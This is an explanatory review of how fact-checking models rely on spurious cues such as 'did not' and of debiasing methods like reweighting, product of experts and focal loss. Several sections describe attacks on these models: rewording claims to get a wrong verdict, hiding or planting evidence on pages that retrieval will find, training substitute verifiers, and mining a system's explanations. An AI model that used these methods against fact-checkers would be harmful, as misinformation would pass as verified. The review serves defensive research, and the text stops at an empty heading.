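# Making fact-checking models robust to misleading cues and adversarial edits: debiasing, causal methods and counterfactual training

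## How a fact-checking model reaches a verdict, and where it can be misled

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual claim holds up against evidence. Its appeal is speed, since a professional fact-checker can spend hours or days on a single claim, as Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*. The central component is a verifier, a model that takes a claim and some evidence and outputs a verdict.

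Verifiers learn from labelled examples, and they often learn spurious cues, which are features of the text that correlate with a verdict in the training data but do not make the claim true or false. The standard example is the words "did not". A verifier that relies on such cues does well on familiar data but fails when they no longer match the correct verdict. People who want a false claim to pass can create these mismatches deliberately. Debiasing means changing the data, the training or the prediction to try to stop a verifier relying on spurious cues. Whether it also makes a verifier harder to fool deliberately is a separate question that is harder to test.

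### From claim to verdict

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses the example claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers". A full system first has to identify the claim as worth checking, then search a collection such as Wikipedia, or the open web, for relevant passages. Older systems rank passages by the words they share with the claim, giving rare words more weight; newer ones compare learned numerical representations of the texts. If the search returns "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons", the verifier compares that sentence with the claim and should answer that the evidence refutes the claim.

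The model then justifies its verdict. It may highlight the decisive words, lay out a chain of logical rules or summarise the evidence in prose. Guo and colleagues warn that a generated explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its verdict. For example, a verifier that rejected the Johnson claim because of the words "did not" could still produce a fluent paragraph about thirteen seasons in Los Angeles. More recent systems emphasise justification more. The one in *RW-Post* (2026) ends with a structured explanation that cites each piece of evidence by number, and *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an attempt to generate whole fact-checking articles.

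Researchers usually call claims "supported" or "refuted" rather than true or false, because the system does not assess whether the evidence itself is reliable. Most approaches assume the source is trustworthy, so "veracity" means agreement with whatever the source contains. This assumption is convenient for research, but it means that anyone who can edit the source could mislead the system.

### FEVER and its three labels

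Most of the attacks and defences in this field use FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) introduced in *FEVER*. Annotators built it in two stages. In the claim-writing stage, they received random sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and used them to write short, single-fact claims. They then altered those claims in six ways: rephrasing, negating, substituting something similar, substituting something dissimilar, making the claim more specific and making it more general. In the guidelines' examples, "Barack Obama toured the UK" becomes "Obama has never been to the UK before" by negation and "Barack Obama visited France" by similar substitution.

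An altered claim is not automatically false. Obama may well have visited France too. Labelling was therefore a separate stage, in which annotators knew the page a claim came from but not the sentence, and chose one of three verdicts:

- SUPPORTS: sentences in Wikipedia give strong reason to believe the claim.
- REFUTES: sentences in Wikipedia give stronger reason to believe that the claim is false.
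- NOT ENOUGH INFO: nothing in Wikipedia settles the matter either way.

For SUPPORTS and REFUTES, annotators also recorded the sentences that justified the label. Both labels require stronger evidence than an everyday reader might expect. A page that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships, so on that evidence alone the label is NOT ENOUGH INFO. Many robustness tests avoid this distinction by using only SUPPORTS and REFUTES.

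### How a verifier learns

For several years the usual verifier was a fine-tuned encoder, a network that turns text into vectors and that developers first train on general text, then on the task. BERT, the best-known encoder, learns its general skills by filling in hidden words and predicting whether one sentence follows another. Soleimani, Monz and Worring (2019), in *BERT for Evidence Retrieval and Claim Verification*, feed it a claim and one evidence sentence as a single input with a marker between them. A small added layer then outputs three probabilities, one for each label. Training on 722,000 such pairs adjusts the network so that the correct label becomes more probable. In the usual formulation, each example contributes a loss of

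−log P(correct label | claim, evidence),

which shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct label approaches one.

At test time, the system of Soleimani and colleagues retrieves five sentences, judges the claim against each one separately, and combines the verdicts with a fixed rule. If any sentence supports the claim, the final verdict is SUPPORTS. If none supports it but at least one refutes it, the verdict is REFUTES. Otherwise, it is NOT ENOUGH INFO. Other systems join the sentences into one string or add a component that weighs them together.

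The loss measures only how well the model's verdict matches the label, not whether the verdict follows from the evidence. If the wording of a claim predicts its label, training can therefore reduce the loss without the network ever comparing the claim with the evidence.

Fact-checking systems built on large language models can now search for evidence themselves before verifying a claim. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) describes this as a move away from classifiers that worked with evidence supplied in the dataset. The systems tested in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) include a simple version in which the model either gives a verdict or requests one more search.

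*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains a fairly small language model, Qwen3-8B, to run the whole investigation. At each turn, the model reads the claim and everything found so far, writes out its reasoning, and then searches, opens a page or stops with a verdict. It can make up to 30 tool calls. The environment hides pages published after the claim and blocks professional fact-checking sites so that the model cannot copy a finished verdict. The system adds a fourth label to the three used in FEVER, for claims where credible evidence conflicts.

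Training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate 4,361 example runs. A larger model produced these runs, GPT-5.1 checked whether each step after the first followed from the evidence, and Wang and colleagues kept only runs that ended in the annotated verdict. The model then trains by reinforcement learning, or trial and error against a score, on 7,483 examples it did not yet solve reliably. A run earns 1 point for the correct verdict, up to 0.15 for economical searching and 0.05 for well-formed output. This score does not include a check on whether the steps follow from the evidence, so a biased guess that happens to match the label still earns the full point, and the model has an incentive to take shortcuts even with a search engine.

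### A shortcut, an edited claim and planted evidence

The Johnson claim can go wrong in three quite different ways.

A verifier may have learned that claims containing "did not" are usually false, and return REFUTES for that reason. This fault is easy to miss when the verdict is correct and nobody has attacked the verifier, but it shows when the evidence changes. For one such claim, Schuster and colleagues wrote an alternative evidence sentence, "He played for the Giants and no other team", which supports the claim. A verifier that reacts to "did not" still returns REFUTES. Real evidence changes too. "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was correct until the tennis player Simona Halep won there in 2019, so a verifier that reads the updated page has to change its verdict.

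A model can also ignore the evidence because it relies on the large store of knowledge it already holds, rather than on a verbal cue. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) treats judging claims from that knowledge as a useful task in its own right. A model that rejects the Johnson claim without seeing any evidence may be drawing on stored information about basketball. If a system is supposed to check claims against evidence, relying on either cues or stored knowledge is a problem when the evidence points the other way, but the two may need different remedies.

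An adversarial edit changes the claim, but not the evidence, to obtain a wrong verdict. For example, someone might submit "Magic Johnson spent his entire career away from the Lakers", which states the same falsehood without "did not", and hope for SUPPORTS. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) list cruder edits, including typing errors, lookalike characters, synonyms, and vague descriptions that replace names and make the right page hard to find. They require an effective attack to keep the claim fluent and its correct label unchanged, because otherwise the error may reflect noise more than faulty reasoning. Only some of these edits exploit a spurious cue, so a verifier that no longer depends on "did not" would not obviously cope better with misspelt names.

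Evidence poisoning places false or altered text where the system will retrieve it. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, distinguish hiding evidence from planting it. To hide the sentence about thirteen seasons, an attacker rewrites it until the search no longer finds it or it no longer settles the question, and the verdict becomes NOT ENOUGH INFO. To plant evidence, the attacker adds the sentence about the Giants to a page the system is likely to retrieve. Under the merging rule of Soleimani and colleagues, if that sentence reaches the top five and the verifier reads it as support, the system accepts the false claim even if it also retrieves the true sentence. Hiding generally requires the power to replace existing text, while planting may require only the power to add some, for instance by creating a new page. People already make such edits by hand. Abdelnabi and Fritz cite a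 Wikipedia edit that changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied".

The sentence about the Giants is a fair test in Schuster's dataset but an attack on a poisoned page, and a verifier that receives only the text cannot distinguish the two cases. Debiasing that trains it to rely on the evidence should also make it rely on planted evidence, unless another part of the system judges the source.

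### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the system. Some have none and rely on general knowledge, such as knowing the cues in a public dataset. Others can submit claims and read the verdicts, so they can reword a claim and try again until it passes. An attacker with the whole model can calculate which change of wording moves the probabilities most. According to Abdelnabi and Fritz, the level of access can depend on whether a company releases its model or offers it only through a web interface.

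Shortcuts can mislead a verifier even without an attacker, and researchers can build tests for them without access to any verifier. Liu and colleagues nonetheless classify such tests as attacks, made with no access to the retriever or the verifier. Most claim edits in their survey are "black-box", meaning that the attacker does not know the model's internal design. That label covers both attackers who can see the model's verdicts and attackers who have no access at all, though the two groups are not equally dangerous.

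An attacker who plants evidence may have access to some parts of a system but not others. Abdelnabi and Fritz give some of their attackers the defender's exact retriever, but never the defender's verifier. The attacker instead trains a substitute verifier on similar data and relies on evidence that fools the substitute also fooling the real one. The explanations a system writes for its readers can also give an attacker useful information. Liu and colleagues describe an attack called Fact2Fiction that uses these explanations to compose false evidence against each part of the system's reasoning.

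### Causal graphs, and three meanings of "counterfactual"

Several defences describe spurious cues with causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from A to B means that A influences B. The negations in FEVER are a good example. During trials, Thorne and colleagues found that most annotators had difficulty negating a claim except by adding "not", and they redesigned the interface to discourage it. Schuster and colleagues trace the negations that remained in false claims to the way annotators altered them. In a simplified graph, the annotator's decision to write a false claim has one arrow to the wording and another to the label:

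"did not" in the claim ← decision to write a false claim → REFUTES

The annotator's decision is a confounder, a factor that influences both the input and the label and so makes them correlate without one causing the other. A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. If a trained verifier reacts to negation, the annotator's decision affects its verdict through the words "did not", so the wording is a mediator. Inside the verifier, the claim should affect the verdict through a comparison with the evidence, which is also a mediator. In a causal graph, a shortcut is a direct arrow from claim to verdict that bypasses this comparison. Researchers draw these graphs from their understanding of how the data arose, so the quality of a correction that relies on a graph depends on how accurate the graph is.

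The word "counterfactual" often appears alongside such graphs and has at least three meanings. In counterfactual inference, it refers to the prediction the verifier would have made without the evidence. Developers can estimate that prediction and subtract it from the ordinary one.

Counterfactual training uses pairs of examples whose small difference changes the correct verdict. For example, "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" and "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" form such a pair when the evidence for both is the sentence about his thirteen seasons with the team. The change can also be in the evidence. VitaminC, a dataset built from factual revisions to Wikipedia, pairs a claim with two nearly identical passages, only one of which supports it.

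Finally, "counterfactual" can describe an imagined state of the world, such as one in which Johnson played only for the Giants. A training pair may use such invented evidence, but it can also use a Wikipedia revision that records a real change.

### Accuracy and attack success

Accuracy is the share of claims that receive the correct verdict. FEVER's development and test sets contain the three labels in equal numbers, so random guessing gets about 33% right. On a balanced test with only SUPPORTS and REFUTES, it gets 50% right, so results from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable. Some papers instead report the FEVER score, which counts a SUPPORTS or REFUTES verdict as correct only if the system also retrieved a complete set of evidence sentences.

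In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples that resemble the training data, such as FEVER's development set for a verifier trained on FEVER. The same annotation habits shaped both sets of data, so a verifier can raise its score as easily by using a shortcut as by checking claims against evidence. In-distribution accuracy is still worth reporting, because a defence that helps on unusual claims may lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

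Liu and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of targeted claims for which the attack produces the verdict the attacker wanted. Suppose a verifier correctly refutes 200 false claims, and an attacker edits all of them to get a SUPPORTS verdict. If the verifier then returns SUPPORTS for 60, NOT ENOUGH INFO for 40 and REFUTES for 100, the attack success rate is 30%, while accuracy has dropped from 100% to 50%. If the verifier had already misjudged some of the claims before the attack, part of that 30% would not be due to the attack, so the rate should be reported with the accuracy on the unedited claims.

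## Spurious cues: where they come from and how they are measured

To measure how much a verifier relies on spurious cues, researchers hide either the claim or the evidence, or build test sets in which neither predicts the verdict on its own, and check how much accuracy remains. Accuracy on FEVER's development set does not measure this reliance.

### What counts as a spurious cue

A feature of the input is a spurious cue for a label if it meets two conditions. First, the label is noticeably more common among training examples with the feature than among training examples in general, so p(label | feature) is higher than p(label). Second, the feature does not determine the correct verdict, which can change if the rest of the input is edited and the feature is kept.

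The words "did not" meet both conditions, but they also carry meaning, since deleting them from the Magic Johnson claim reverses the correct verdict. The problem is therefore the learned link between the words and the label. A verifier that ignored negation would no longer rely on this link, but it would give the same verdict on both versions of the claim.

A politician's name is a harder case. If a politician really does feature in many false claims, the correlation is a fact about politics and may well hold in next year's claims too. The name can therefore help an editor decide which claims to check first. It is still a spurious cue for a verifier, because it adds nothing once the evidence settles the verdict. One way to test whether a verifier relies on the name is to replace it with an invented one in both the claim and the evidence. The correct verdict stays the same, so the verifier's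 verdict should too. A verifier that fails this test will tend to reject true claims about the politician.

Topics and events can also be spurious cues. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing*, give the example of an accident that attracts mostly fake stories while the training data is collected. A model can learn to treat the accident's keywords as signs of falsehood, which stops working when the news changes.

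World knowledge bears on whether a claim is true, so it is not a spurious cue in the sense above. For example, the claim "Telemundo is an English-language television network" looks wrong to anyone who knows that the channel broadcasts in Spanish, even before they read any evidence. This knowledge becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it instead of the evidence. This happens when a verifier still rejects the Telemundo claim after reading a passage, invented by Schuster and colleagues, that describes Telemundo as an English-language network.

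A verifier still needs world knowledge. For example, it needs the fact that Los Angeles is not in Cuba to treat someone's membership of a Los Angeles gang as evidence against the claim that they spent their whole life in Cuba. Using knowledge to connect the evidence to the claim is legitimate, but it becomes a prior-knowledge shortcut when it lets the verifier predict the verdict without the evidence.

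### How much the claim alone predicts

Schuster and colleagues measured the problem in FEVER by training BERT on the claims without the evidence. This claim-only model reached 61.7% accuracy on the development set, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, the leading verifier from the FEVER competition, which used the evidence, scored only about 8 points higher.

BERT's developers trained it partly on Wikipedia, so some of the 61.7% could reflect stored facts. To estimate how much, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of an older encoder, InferSent, on the claims. One started with a random vector for each word and scored 54.1%. The other started with GloVe vectors, which carry some knowledge from general text, and scored 57.3%. The random version, which had no prior knowledge of the words, was already 21 points above chance, and the GloVe vectors added only 3. This supports their view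 that wording matters more than knowledge. However, GloVe stores far less about the world than BERT does, so the comparison does not show how much of BERT's score came from stored facts.

A claim-only model shows that cues exist, but not which ones. To find them, Schuster and colleagues counted short word sequences in the training claims. The obvious measure is p(l | w), the share of a phrase w's occurrences that come with label l, but it favours rare phrases: one that occurs once, in a refuted claim, gets a perfect score. They used local mutual information instead:

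LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here p(w, l) is the number of times the phrase occurs with the label, divided by the number of occurrences of all phrases. The logarithm is zero when the phrase and the label are statistically independent, and grows as the association becomes stronger. Multiplying by p(w, l) gives more weight to common phrases.

For example, suppose a dataset has a million phrase occurrences, a third of them in refuted claims. A phrase that occurs once, in a refuted claim, has an LMI of about 1 × 10⁻⁶ (using natural logarithms). A phrase that occurs 1,000 times, 830 of them in refuted claims, has an LMI of about 760 × 10⁻⁶. A model gains much more from learning the common phrase, even though it is a less reliable sign that a claim is refuted.

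In FEVER's training set, "did not" had the highest LMI for REFUTES, and 83% of its occurrences had that label. The share was higher for "yet to", at 90%, but its LMI was only half as high. Most of the other top phrases were also negative, such as "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to". For some phrases, the share was higher in the development set, reaching 90% for "did not" and 97% for "refused to".

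Counting phrases misses cues that are not fixed word sequences, such as a topic combined with a tone. A high LMI also does not prove that a trained verifier uses the phrase.

### Building a test that the claim alone cannot pass

If a claim always has the same label in a test set, a model can predict the label without using the evidence. Schuster and colleagues prevented this by making every claim appear once with each label. The construction begins with a FEVER pair labeled REFUTES, in which the claim is "Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life" and the evidence places Williams in the West Side Crips, a street gang from South Central Los Angeles.

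They then wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence by hand. The new claim is "Stanley Williams moved from Cuba to California when he was 15 years old". The new evidence, which is invented, has him born in Havana and never leaving the country. This pair is also labelled REFUTES, but the facts are reversed, so each claim now fits the other claim's evidence. Crossing them gives four pairs:

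| | Evidence: member of a Los Angeles gang | Evidence: born in Havana, never left Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: stayed in Cuba his whole life | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |
| Claim: moved to California at 15 | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |

A claim-only model receives the same input for both cells of a row, so it gives the same verdict in both. If it always answers SUPPORTS or REFUTES, it is right in one cell and wrong in the other, and its accuracy over the whole set is exactly 50%. If it sometimes answers NOT ENOUGH INFO, its accuracy is lower. This holds whatever the model has learned about negation or about Williams. A model that sees only the evidence is limited in the same way, because it receives the same input for both cells of a column.

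The set grew from 239 FEVER pairs to 956. Writing such pairs involves some judgement. For example, the gang evidence does not mention Cuba or the age of 15, so calling it support for the second claim is generous. Still, two annotators who checked 285 of the pairs agreed with the labels 94% of the time.

NSMN scored 81.8% on the SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims in FEVER's development set, but 58.7% on the new pairs. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and ESIM, an older network that compares two sentences, fell from 80.8% to 55.9%. Schuster and colleagues had picked only original pairs that NSMN classified correctly. This may have made the new pairs harder for NSMN in particular, because a verifier that gets the original right because of its wording will get the crossed pair wrong. But BERT and ESIM fell by more, so the selection is unlikely to be the main explanation.

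Cues are probably not the only reason for the drop. Much of the new evidence contradicts Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's pretraining data. Schuster and colleagues conjecture that bias in the training data causes the drop. The claim-only results support this conjecture well, but the symmetric score alone cannot distinguish a verifier that relies on cues such as "did not" from one that relies on facts learned in pretraining.

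### Cues in the evidence and in real-world claims

A claim-only model cannot detect cues in the evidence. Zhang, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Causal Walk*, found one such cue in PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims that a verifier can settle only by combining several sentences of evidence. A sentence beginning "The post was flagged as part" occurs 85 times in the training set, mostly with the label REFUTES. The flag is a reason to check a post but doesn't indicate whether its content is accurate. A verifier can still use this sentence alone to reach the correct verdict, and so appear to have reasoned through all the evidence.

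Liu, Wu and colleagues looked for both kinds of cue in claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. They trained each of four models on the claim alone, the evidence alone, and both together. They measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight however common it is. On PolitiFact, BERT scored 0.63 with the claim alone, 0.64 with the evidence alone and 0.65 with both. Across all four models and both sites, using both inputs raised the score by less than 0.03 over the better single input.

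Some of the evidence-only score may be legitimate, because a retrieved article can repeat a claim and debunk it. But much of what the models learned was evidently specific to one site. When trained on Snopes with both inputs, they scored only 0.49 to 0.55 on PolitiFact, not much better than guessing between two labels, while the same models trained on PolitiFact scored 0.65 or 0.66.

Thorne and Vlachos (2020) made a similar comparison with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*. Each row gives accuracy on one dataset with the claim alone and with a second sentence added.

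| Dataset | Claim alone | Claim and second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, three labels | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| FEVER, SUPPORTS and REFUTES only | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| MultiFC | 46.0% | 44.8% |
| Liar-Plus, true or false only | 72.6% | 70.5% |

MultiFC and Liar-Plus contain claims that people really made, and on both datasets adding the second sentence lowered RoBERTa's accuracy slightly. Thorne and Vlachos point out that the second sentence in these datasets is not evidence, so the drop does not show that RoBERTa ignored evidence. The results still show that real claims can predict their labels too. Thorne and Vlachos attribute this to political viewpoints in the data, whereas FEVER's bias comes from mental shortcuts its annotators took. They consider the FEVER bias more serious.

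Newer datasets still contain cues that let models predict verdicts from the claim alone. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tests a simple classifier that uses only which words a claim contains. Its macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 6.5 points above random on SciFact, which contains scientific claims written by experts, and 13.7 points above random on AVeriTeC, which uses claims from the open web. On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, it scored 26.7 points above random and beat two leading fact-checking systems that had access to evidence. Part of its advantage over those systems came from poor retrieval. Giving Llama 3.1 the retrieved passages lowered its accuracy on ClimateCheck by about 20 points, so the passages did influence its verdicts.

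### What symmetric, hard and adversarial sets can prove

A symmetric set gives the strongest guarantee, but only that a model scoring above 50% on complete sets of four uses the claim and the evidence together. Such a score does not show that the model understands either. In another of Schuster's examples, one claim calls the actor Tim Roth English and the other calls him American, and the two evidence sentences differ in the same way. A model that only checks whether the nationalities match gets all four pairs right.

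*When Verification Fails* (2026) describes a more serious shortcut of this type. A claim often makes several assertions, and a model may check only the most prominent one. With "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers for 20 seasons", for example, it might confirm the team and ignore the number. The paper argues that three established benchmarks for clinical trials, scientific tables and charts cannot distinguish this shortcut from full verification, because their false claims usually get the prominent point wrong. Hiding the claim or the evidence would not expose the shortcut either, since it needs both.

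To make a "hard" set, researchers train a claim-only model and keep only the test items that it gets wrong. This takes little effort, works on any dataset and uses the original claims instead of artificial ones. A verifier that relies on the same cues will do badly on this set. However, the selection also reverses the cues. Suppose there are only two labels and the claim-only model answers REFUTES whenever it sees "did not". Every "did not" claim in the hard set must then be labelled SUPPORTS. A verifier that had learned the opposite rule would get all of these claims right without reading the evidence, so a defence that overcorrects can score misleadingly well on a hard set. On a symmetric set, the same verifier would score only 50%. Hard sets also collect mislabelled claims, and their contents depend on which claim-only model made the selection.

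Adversarial sets contain claims designed to mislead verifiers. Adversarial FEVER creates them with fixed attack rules. A good score shows that a verifier copes with those rules, but not that it has stopped using cues, because a rule may exploit some other weakness, such as trouble with long or indirect sentences. For the same reason, a low score is not enough to identify the weakness responsible. Zhang and colleagues used a large language model to build a symmetric and an adversarial version of PolitiHop. This takes much less work than writing examples by hand, but machine-written text can have regularities of its own, so such sets need claim-only and evidence-only checks too.

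Comparing scores between papers is risky because the name "Symmetric FEVER" covers more than one dataset. Schuster's paper describes 956 pairs and reports accuracy on the new ones. Thorne and Vlachos describe a release of 1,420 examples, split into development and test halves. BERT without debiasing scored 58.3% in Schuster's experiment and 74.8% in theirs. That 16.5-point difference is five times the gain that Schuster reports for BERT from re-weighting the training examples. Differences in training may explain part of it, but a reader who put both results in one table could easily mistake a change of test set for a successful defence. Thorne and Vlachos also train their defended models on the development half, so those models have already seen examples like the ones in the test half. It is safest to compare gains measured within one paper, with the defended and undefended verifiers tested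 on the same version of the dataset.

### Language models that answer from memory

Large language models can draw on far more stored knowledge than BERT could when judging a claim. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to judge claims without evidence. It labelled nearly half of them as lacking enough evidence and gave a verdict on the rest. They then slanted the search by having the model write supporting, refuting or neutral articles to guide retrieval. About half of the retrieved evidence was unique to each slant, yet the verdicts remained stable. The model may have relied on stored knowledge, or the different passages may have pointed to the same answer, since the slant affected which passages the search found but not what they said.

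In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got 64.0% of AVeriTeC claims right without evidence and 70.8% with it, so most of its accuracy did not depend on retrieval. These scores do not show what the model does when the evidence contradicts the answer it would give without evidence. Testing that requires removing or changing the evidence.

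In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) test how models' verdicts change when the evidence is removed. The model reads a claim and a document, gives a verdict and cites the sentences behind it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for four rounds. Once the relevant evidence is gone, the model should switch to NOT ENOUGH INFO, so its accuracy against the original label should fall to zero. On FEVER, after the first deletion, Llama 3.1 8B kept 56% of its original accuracy, GPT-4o-mini 45% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 25%.

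Ordinary fine-tuning on FEVER made this much worse. It raised the Llama model's accuracy from 83% to 96%, which by itself would suggest a better verifier, but the fine-tuned model kept 89% of that accuracy even after four rounds of deletions.

Deng and colleagues attribute the persistence mainly to stored knowledge, but there are other possible reasons. They acknowledge that FEVER's annotators did not mark every relevant sentence, so a document may still contain valid evidence after a deletion. They also left NOT ENOUGH INFO claims out of the training data, so ordinary fine-tuning never trained the model to give that answer.

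The claim's wording may also matter. The fine-tuned model kept 89% of its 96% accuracy, or about 86%, while RoBERTa reached 79% on FEVER's two-label version from the claims alone. Much of what looks like memory could therefore be reliance on the negation cue, which the model learns from fine-tuning on FEVER. Repeating the test with invented people and places, about which the model has no stored facts, would help separate memory from the cue.

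Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested whether language models correct a wrong verdict when shown evidence against it. Seven models first judged each claim repeatedly without evidence, and a model counted as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. When a model was wrong, they showed it correct evidence. Models switched to the right verdict in only 25% to 44% of the cases where they had been confidently wrong. They generally corrected uncertain errors more often. DeepSeek-v3, for example, corrected 67% of its uncertain errors and 41% of its confident ones.

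When a model was right, they showed it false evidence that GPT-4o had written by altering the real evidence. DeepSeek-v3 kept 72% of its confident correct verdicts, but Llama 3 8B kept only 30%, which means it followed the false evidence about 70% of the time. It also failed to follow correct evidence about 70% of the time, and a tendency to keep its first verdict cannot explain both results. The altered evidence may have contradicted the claim more plainly than the real evidence did, in which case some errors went uncorrected because the model misunderstood the evidence.

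Results on recent events are also hard to interpret. When Llama 3 8B was confidently wrong about claims concerning events after its training, it accepted correct evidence for 95% of them. But all the claims in this part of the test were true, so a model that tends to answer "supported" whenever it sees a relevant passage would do just as well.

In this part of their test, Sun and colleagues count it as a success when a model keeps a correct verdict despite false evidence, but on Schuster's symmetric set the same behaviour is an error. Which result matters more depends on whether the verifier or another part of the system is supposed to judge the source.

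Other experiments suggest that models do not generally ignore text that conflicts with their memory. *MillStone* (2025) reports that the 2024 study behind ConflictBank, a dataset of 533,000 claim-evidence pairs, found language models highly receptive to outside evidence, although they preferred evidence that agreed with their memory. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) asked models to turn structured facts into sentences. Making the facts false lowered the faithfulness of the sentences by only 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5. However, this is an easier test than fact-checking, because the model does not have to judge whether the facts are true.

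## Debiasing by giving biased training examples less weight

A verifier learns to associate "did not" with REFUTES because most training claims containing those words have that label. One remedy is to keep the data but change how much each example counts during training. Examples whose label can be guessed from the claim alone count for less, and examples whose wording suggests the wrong label count for more. Researchers identify the biased examples either by counting phrases or by training a model on the claims alone.

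### Balancing phrases before training

Schuster and colleagues count phrases. They give each training example i an extra weight αᵢ, which is never negative, and multiply the example's loss by 1 + αᵢ. For each phrase w and label c, they then calculate a weighted share:

b(w, c) = (total weight of examples with phrase w and label c) / (total weight of examples with phrase w)

If every αᵢ is zero, this is simply the share of claims with the phrase that have that label. Before training the verifier, they choose the weights that minimise

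Σ_w max_c b(w, c) + λ‖α‖

The first term falls as the most common label for each phrase becomes less dominant. The second penalizes large extra weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Suppose there are two labels and 100 claims contain "did not", of which 83 are labelled REFUTES and 17 SUPPORTS. If each of the 17 counts about 4.9 times, the two groups have equal influence and the phrase no longer predicts the label. Real claims contain many phrases, and changing a claim's weight affects all of them, so the weights have to be a compromise. No weight falls below 1, so biased examples lose weight only relative to the others.

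The weighting spread the cue phrases almost evenly across the three labels in FEVER's training set. The weighted share of "did not" that went with REFUTES fell from 83% to 35%, and the share for "yet to" fell from 90% to 33%. The effect on accuracy was much smaller. BERT improved from 58.3% to 61.6% on the new symmetric pairs but fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on FEVER's development set. ESIM, an older network, gained 3.4 points on the symmetric pairs and lost 4.8 on the development set. Schuster and colleagues attribute the losses to bias in the development set, where using the cues helps verifiers score higher.

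Removing the correlation between individual phrases and the labels should have helped more if those phrases were the main problem. The model's stored knowledge may explain some of the remaining errors, as may cues other than fixed phrases. A claim-only model can pick up such cues, which is one reason later methods use one.

### Product of experts

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train a small claim-only classifier alongside the main model, which sees both the claim and the evidence. During training, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give each label, then rescale the results to add up to one:

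p_product(k) = p_claim(k) · p_main(k) / Σⱼ p_claim(j) · p_main(j)

The main model's loss is −log p_product(correct label). The claim-only classifier has its own loss, which does not update any part of the network that the two models share. Otherwise, the main model would learn the cues through the shared part. After training, the developers discard the claim-only classifier and use the main model alone.

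The error signal is how strongly an example pushes up the main model's score for the correct label. In ordinary training it is 1 − p_main(correct label), and with a product of experts it is 1 − p_product(correct label). If the claim-only classifier confidently predicts the correct label, p_product(correct label) is high, so the main model learns little from the example.

Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5, so the error signal in ordinary training is 0.5. When "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" is paired with the evidence about thirteen seasons, the correct label is REFUTES, and the claim-only classifier might give it 0.9. The normalized product of the two models' probabilities is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so the error signal falls to 0.1. When the same claim is paired with the evidence that Johnson played only for the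 Giants, the correct label is SUPPORTS, and the claim-only classifier gives it 0.1. The normalized product is also 0.1, so the error signal rises to 0.9.

An example's influence also depends on the main model's prediction, so a biased example regains some influence when the main model gets it badly wrong. If the main model gave REFUTES a probability of only 0.1 in the first case, the product and the signal would both be 0.5.

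### Debiased focal loss

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also propose debiased focal loss, which multiplies the main model's ordinary loss by a factor that depends only on the claim-only classifier:

−(1 − p_claim(correct label))^γ · log p_main(correct label)

The exponent γ controls how strong the debiasing is. Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary loss. At γ = 2, the value used for FEVER, the two Johnson examples have weights of 0.01 and 0.81. The table compares the methods when the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5.

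| Probability the claim-only model gives the correct label | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error signal, ordinary training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error signal, product of experts | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weight in focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Error signal, focal loss | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.405 |

The misleading claim has nine times the influence of the giveaway claim with a product of experts, and 81 times with focal loss. With focal loss, the main model learns almost nothing from giveaway claims, no matter how badly it performs on them.

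Strong down-weighting can reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested focal loss on natural language inference, the closely related task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. With the older encoder InferSent, focal loss raised accuracy on a hard set from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered it on the ordinary test from 84.2% to 73.5%. BERT lost only about one point on the ordinary test, so a stronger model may depend less on the giveaway examples.

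### How much the two methods gain

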